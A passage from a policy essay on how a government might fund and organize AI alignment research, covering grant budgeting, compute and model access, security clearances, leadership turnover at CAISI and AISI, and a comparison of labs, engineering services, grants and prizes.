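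Multi-year commitments explain part of the fall. Suppose an agency pays for four-year grants and its budget grows by 15% a year, about the rate of the NIH doubling. In the last year of growth, 30% of the budget goes to new grants. The next year the budget is flat, so the only money for new grants comes from grants that have just ended, which is 20% of the budget. New awards fall by a third, even though the total budget is unchanged.

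People without a grant suffer most from such a drop. By the mid-2000s, scientists with PhDs won their first major independent NIH grant at about 42 on average, up from their mid-thirties around 1980. The doubling did not reverse that trend. In alignment, a similar stop could push juniors out just before they became leads, after experts had spent years training them.

An agency can avoid the sudden drop by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it makes the award. This leaves money for fewer projects in the first year, which politicians may not like.

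### What a state can supply

Compute is easy for a state to buy, but some agendas need much more of it than others. Researchers who train debaters or measure the learning coefficient in large models could use a data center immediately, while ARC's smallest test networks need little compute.

The best use of a large government program might be to train a large model purely for study. Engineers could save thousands of copies during training, so researchers could test whether findings from small networks transfer to a large one, such as the training stages Timaeus found. The engineers could also hide known variables in the training text, as Jerpelea did on a smaller scale. Results would then be easier to judge, because researchers looking for belief states could check their answers against the correct ones. A company has little commercial reason to pay for such a model.

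Access to companies' own models has so far come in short testing periods. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also describes a November bill that would make reviews mandatory and require information about training.

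Thirty days may be enough to test for dangerous abilities, but not to follow a network's development unless the company also hands over copies saved during training. Fist and colleagues propose placing CAISI staff inside the companies, which would suit this research better if some of them knew the theories.

A state can also provide guards, isolated networks and counterintelligence, so companies might trust its researchers with more access to their models. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of US models, which would give it more access to them than the US government has.

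Higher salaries would have a limited effect. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion in two years, and some of them want the same researchers. Basic pay for most US civil servants is capped at about $200,000, half of ARC's top salary. A government can avoid this cap by paying outside organizations, but if it competes for the same 15 leads, it will mostly raise their pay.

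Long contracts would probably do more to increase the number of leads, because becoming one takes years. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award pays selected scientists up to $700,000 a year for five years and doesn't require a detailed experimental plan. At the academic rate assumed for the UK programs, that amount would support a group of five or six. According to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, the US administration wants to expand this kind of funding. But Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so a five-year funding commitment might not be safe.

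### What it may impose

A government that guards frontier models will want to vet the people who use them. Clearances can take many months and often exclude foreigners. Murfet worked in Melbourne, and people in Argentina and Italy worked on the 2026 debate experiments. A program that required clearances for all its work would lose many of the people who have helped these agendas grow.

Secrecy would also stop outsiders from correcting mistakes, as three computer scientists did with the main theorem on prover-estimator debate.

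Los Alamos partly avoided this problem. Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole project, although the army preferred to tell people only what they needed to know. But everyone at those meetings had already been cleared to work there. An alignment program could instead publish its theory and toy-model experiments and keep only model weights and methods of attack secret, so that few theorists would need clearances.

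Fixed milestones work well for managing software but poorly for managing theory. Debate theorists, for example, took five years to get from the obfuscated arguments problem to prover-estimator debate. Theorists who have to deliver something every year have a reason to promise another toy-model experiment, because they can finish it on time. Huxiu reports that some scientists have a similar worry about the Genesis Mission, which drops weak projects after short trials, much as venture capitalists do. They fear that this will harm long-term basic research.

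Deadlines can still help funders decide whether to stop. Christiano expects that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A funder could agree in advance to review the agenda then and check whether ARC had explained the AlgZoo networks.

Leaders of government AI bodies also change often. Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026 after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. In Britain, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that AISI has replaced its interim director and that the government has scrapped the department where the institute began. Irving had already left. By contrast, Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, stayed until after the war.

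A theory-led agenda is harder for a new director to take over than a testing program, which a successor can learn from its written procedures. The agenda depends partly on the director's judgment of which problems matter, and a successor may need a year or more to acquire that judgment. Grants already signed are less vulnerable, because researchers can finish their work whoever is in charge. An agency could also leave scientific choices to a lead researcher outside government, so that a change of minister or director wouldn't affect them.

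### Four ways to organize the work

A government could put everyone in one laboratory, build an engineering service around a few theorists, pay outside groups to work on written problems, or offer prizes.

| Design | Limit it eases | Limit it worsens | Sign that it can use more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central laboratory | Compute, along with access to large models | Tacit understanding in the rest of the field, because it hires leads away from smaller groups | People it trained choose projects without the founders' help, and others build on the results |
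| Small core with a large engineering service | Transfer, because engineers can quickly repeat toy experiments on large models | Judging results, because everything comes back to a few theorists | Theorists are waiting for experiments, and the results change their plans |
| Grants on written problems | Tacit understanding, because an expert chooses each problem once for many groups | Judging results, because they come from dozens of separate teams | Grant holders propose new problems that the theorists adopt |
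| Prizes with a scoring rule | Judging results, because a program can rank the entries | Transfer, if the rule rewards tricks that work only on toy networks | Winning methods still work after the judges change the networks |

A central laboratory makes security and weekly contact between theories easiest, as Resolution's founders argue for their own organization. It would also do the most damage if it failed. If it hired ten of the 15 leads, the groups outside would have room for about a third as many people as before. Everyone inside would depend on one budget and one director, who can change quickly, as happened at CAISI and AISI. I would therefore wait to build one until at least one theory has produced a result that holds in a frontier model.

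The engineering service most resembles Los Alamos. At that laboratory's ratio, 15 theorists would have 240 to 360 colleagues, more than the estimate allows. But AI agents can now do much of the routine coding, so a service of 30 to 50 people might be enough at first. A few of them would need to know the theory well enough to send back badly defined requests. ARIA's software teams had to start work before the theorists had finished defining the language, whereas a permanent service could do other jobs while it waited.

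The US has begun something similar to the Alignment Project's list of written problems. AI Forge, run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), is a program for university research on AI for national security. DARPA (2026) drew its list of research challenges partly from a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. NSF then asked universities what they could contribute, and it plans a forum where universities can meet companies and officials.

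The AI Forge organizers will revise the list of challenges every six months. This keeps the list current, but it will change three times during a two-year project that begins with a new version. A list based on agreement among companies and agencies will also tend to favor problems they already have, such as making today's models secure, so theorists would have to add the questions that only they recognize.

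Selection also takes up scientists' time. If each of the 5,000 applications to the Genesis Mission took two weeks to write (a guess), together they took about 200 years of work, and more than 94% of them failed. A short first stage, like the Alignment Project's, would avoid much of that waste.

Fist and colleagues think prizes work best when a funder can state a clear goal but doesn't know which team or approach will reach it. They propose prizes for technology that would let countries check how others use AI chips, a field with barely 50 people by some optimistic counts. They suggest small prizes for well-defined problems and a larger contest that gives the best teams their own computing clusters. US law already allows agencies to run such contests with private money.

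ARC's estimation contest fits this description, but its first phase rewarded sampling until the organizers changed the networks. Most questions in the other agendas don't have a score yet. Losing entrants also get no salary or adviser, so prizes will produce few leads unless the funder offers the best entrants a job or a grant afterwards.

A sensible program would probably start with grants and a small engineering service, and add prizes wherever somebody finds a good scoring rule. It could begin with the 100 to 210 people the existing leads can support. Once a year, someone outside the program could check for the signs in the table and count the leads. If the number had risen from 15 to 20, the program would have room for about a third more staff. If it hadn't risen, the program should put more money into long contracts for the best juniors before hiring more newcomers.
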